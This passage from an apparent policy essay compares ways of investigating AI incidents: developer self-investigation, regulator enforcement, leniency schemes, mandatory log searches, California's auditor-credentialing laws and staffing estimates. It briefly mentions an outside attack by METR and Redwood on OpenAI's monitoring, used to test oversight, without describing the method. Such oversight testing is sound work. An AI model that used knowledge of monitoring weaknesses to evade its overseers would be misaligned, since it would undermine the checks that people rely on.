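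Average speed makes the developer-first design look somewhat better than it is, because the developers most likely to stall may be those with the most to hide. A regulator could reduce this problem by no longer letting a developer audit itself first if it had misused that opportunity before.

### Cover-ups and deliberate ignorance

A certified self-investigation could be more useful to a dishonest developer than an uncertified one, because the developer could show the certificate to customers, journalists and judges. DT Next's *The fix isn't hard*, by a former OpenAI safety researcher, complains that OpenAI limited the scope of METR and Redwood's work. The article adds that OpenAI failed to disclose another incident even when 31 members of Congress asked, and allegedly pressed staff to limit an investigation into it. OpenAI disputes that it pressed staff.

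The planted cases and the early check of the plan would catch some of this, but not a manager who quietly told staff to leave something alone. To learn of such an instruction, the outside body needs to interview people and protect them afterwards. A certificate should therefore cover only what the body has tested. If the certificate covered the technical findings but not the managers' conduct, a developer could hardly present it as full clearance. The law could also let the body withdraw a certificate and reopen the case when new facts appear.

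Direct enforcement has the opposite weakness, because a developer that expects a fine for every failure it finds may search less, as in the model of self-auditing. Other developers' lawyers have probably noticed that the complaint California filed against OpenAI on 16 November cites the company's own disclosures. SB 53 slightly weakens the incentive to search further, because its reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident and it doesn't expressly require anyone to search old test records.

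A regulator can discourage developers from staying ignorant of problems by requiring them to keep their test logs and search them at regular intervals. Failing to search would then be a violation, and much easier to prove than a hidden break-in. Developers also need their logs to train and repair their models, so they can't stop recording. The greater danger is that staff stop writing down what they think the logs mean. An engineer who notices something odd may phone a colleague instead of filing a note, and nobody can later establish who knew. No rule can prevent this entirely, but a developer has less reason to discourage such notes if its staff expect leniency for reporting a problem.

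### Mixed designs

Leniency with enforcement in reserve is the mixed design closest to the economic theory. The developer investigates first and pays a much smaller penalty if its work passes the test. If the work fails, the developer pays the full penalty and the outside body takes over the investigation. The outside body needs enough skilled staff for developers to believe it could do so.

Suppose developers report 80 incidents a year that deserve an investigation, about as many as OpenAI alone reported to California. If the regulator investigated first and each incident took three people three months, it would need 60 full-time investigators. If developers investigated first, checking each investigation might take two people three weeks, as METR and Redwood's attack on OpenAI's monitoring did. The regulator would then need about 10 people for the checks, plus six more to take over one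 case in ten. For comparison, the EU recently added 38 people to its AI Office, and they have to watch the whole industry.

Recruiting specialists could be harder than finding the money to pay them. METR raised about $71m in commitments in six months, and developers can pay more than either METR or a government. A small agency could borrow specialists from evaluators, but it would need rules about whom those specialists had worked for.

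California has started to write such rules. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that create a register of AI auditors and a second, voluntary tier of auditors with state credentials. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not check their own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, was materially responsible at the audited company for what is being audited. Registration was due to become compulsory in 2029, though Newsom has since brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

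The California laws don't require developers to have an audit, but having one can reduce a developer's liability for harm. This is a form of leniency that rewards developers for looking for problems rather than confessing to them. It could also reward a cursory audit that finds nothing, so its value depends on how strictly the state supervises the auditors. Newsom's order also raises the possibility of placing credentialed auditors inside frontier developers. They would need desks, logins and permission to read transcripts without asking each time. Singh notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised outside evaluators access comparable to employees'. On-site auditors would notice problems sooner than visiting ones, but they might also become friends with the people they were checking, so the state would have to rotate them.

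Another mixed design divides the work by subject. Outside specialists lead the search for the technical cause, with help from the developer's engineers, as a manufacturer's engineers help in an NTSB investigation. A regulator investigates what managers knew. The specialists need the models, the training data and a lot of computing power, while the regulator needs subpoenas, lawyers and skilled interviewers. Staff would speak more freely to the specialists if the law kept their statements from the regulator. The regulator would still need its own access to the logs and emails, because otherwise the developer could use the technical inquiry to hide evidence.

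Any design that holds an outside investigator in reserve has to keep that investigator in practice, because people who only check other people's reports may not know how to run an investigation when a developer fails the test. The outside body could lead one in ten investigations from the start, chosen at random, even when the developer has an excellent record. In the example, this would require six more people and take up some cooperative developers' time. It would also provide the only direct comparison of what developers and outsiders find when each investigates first.
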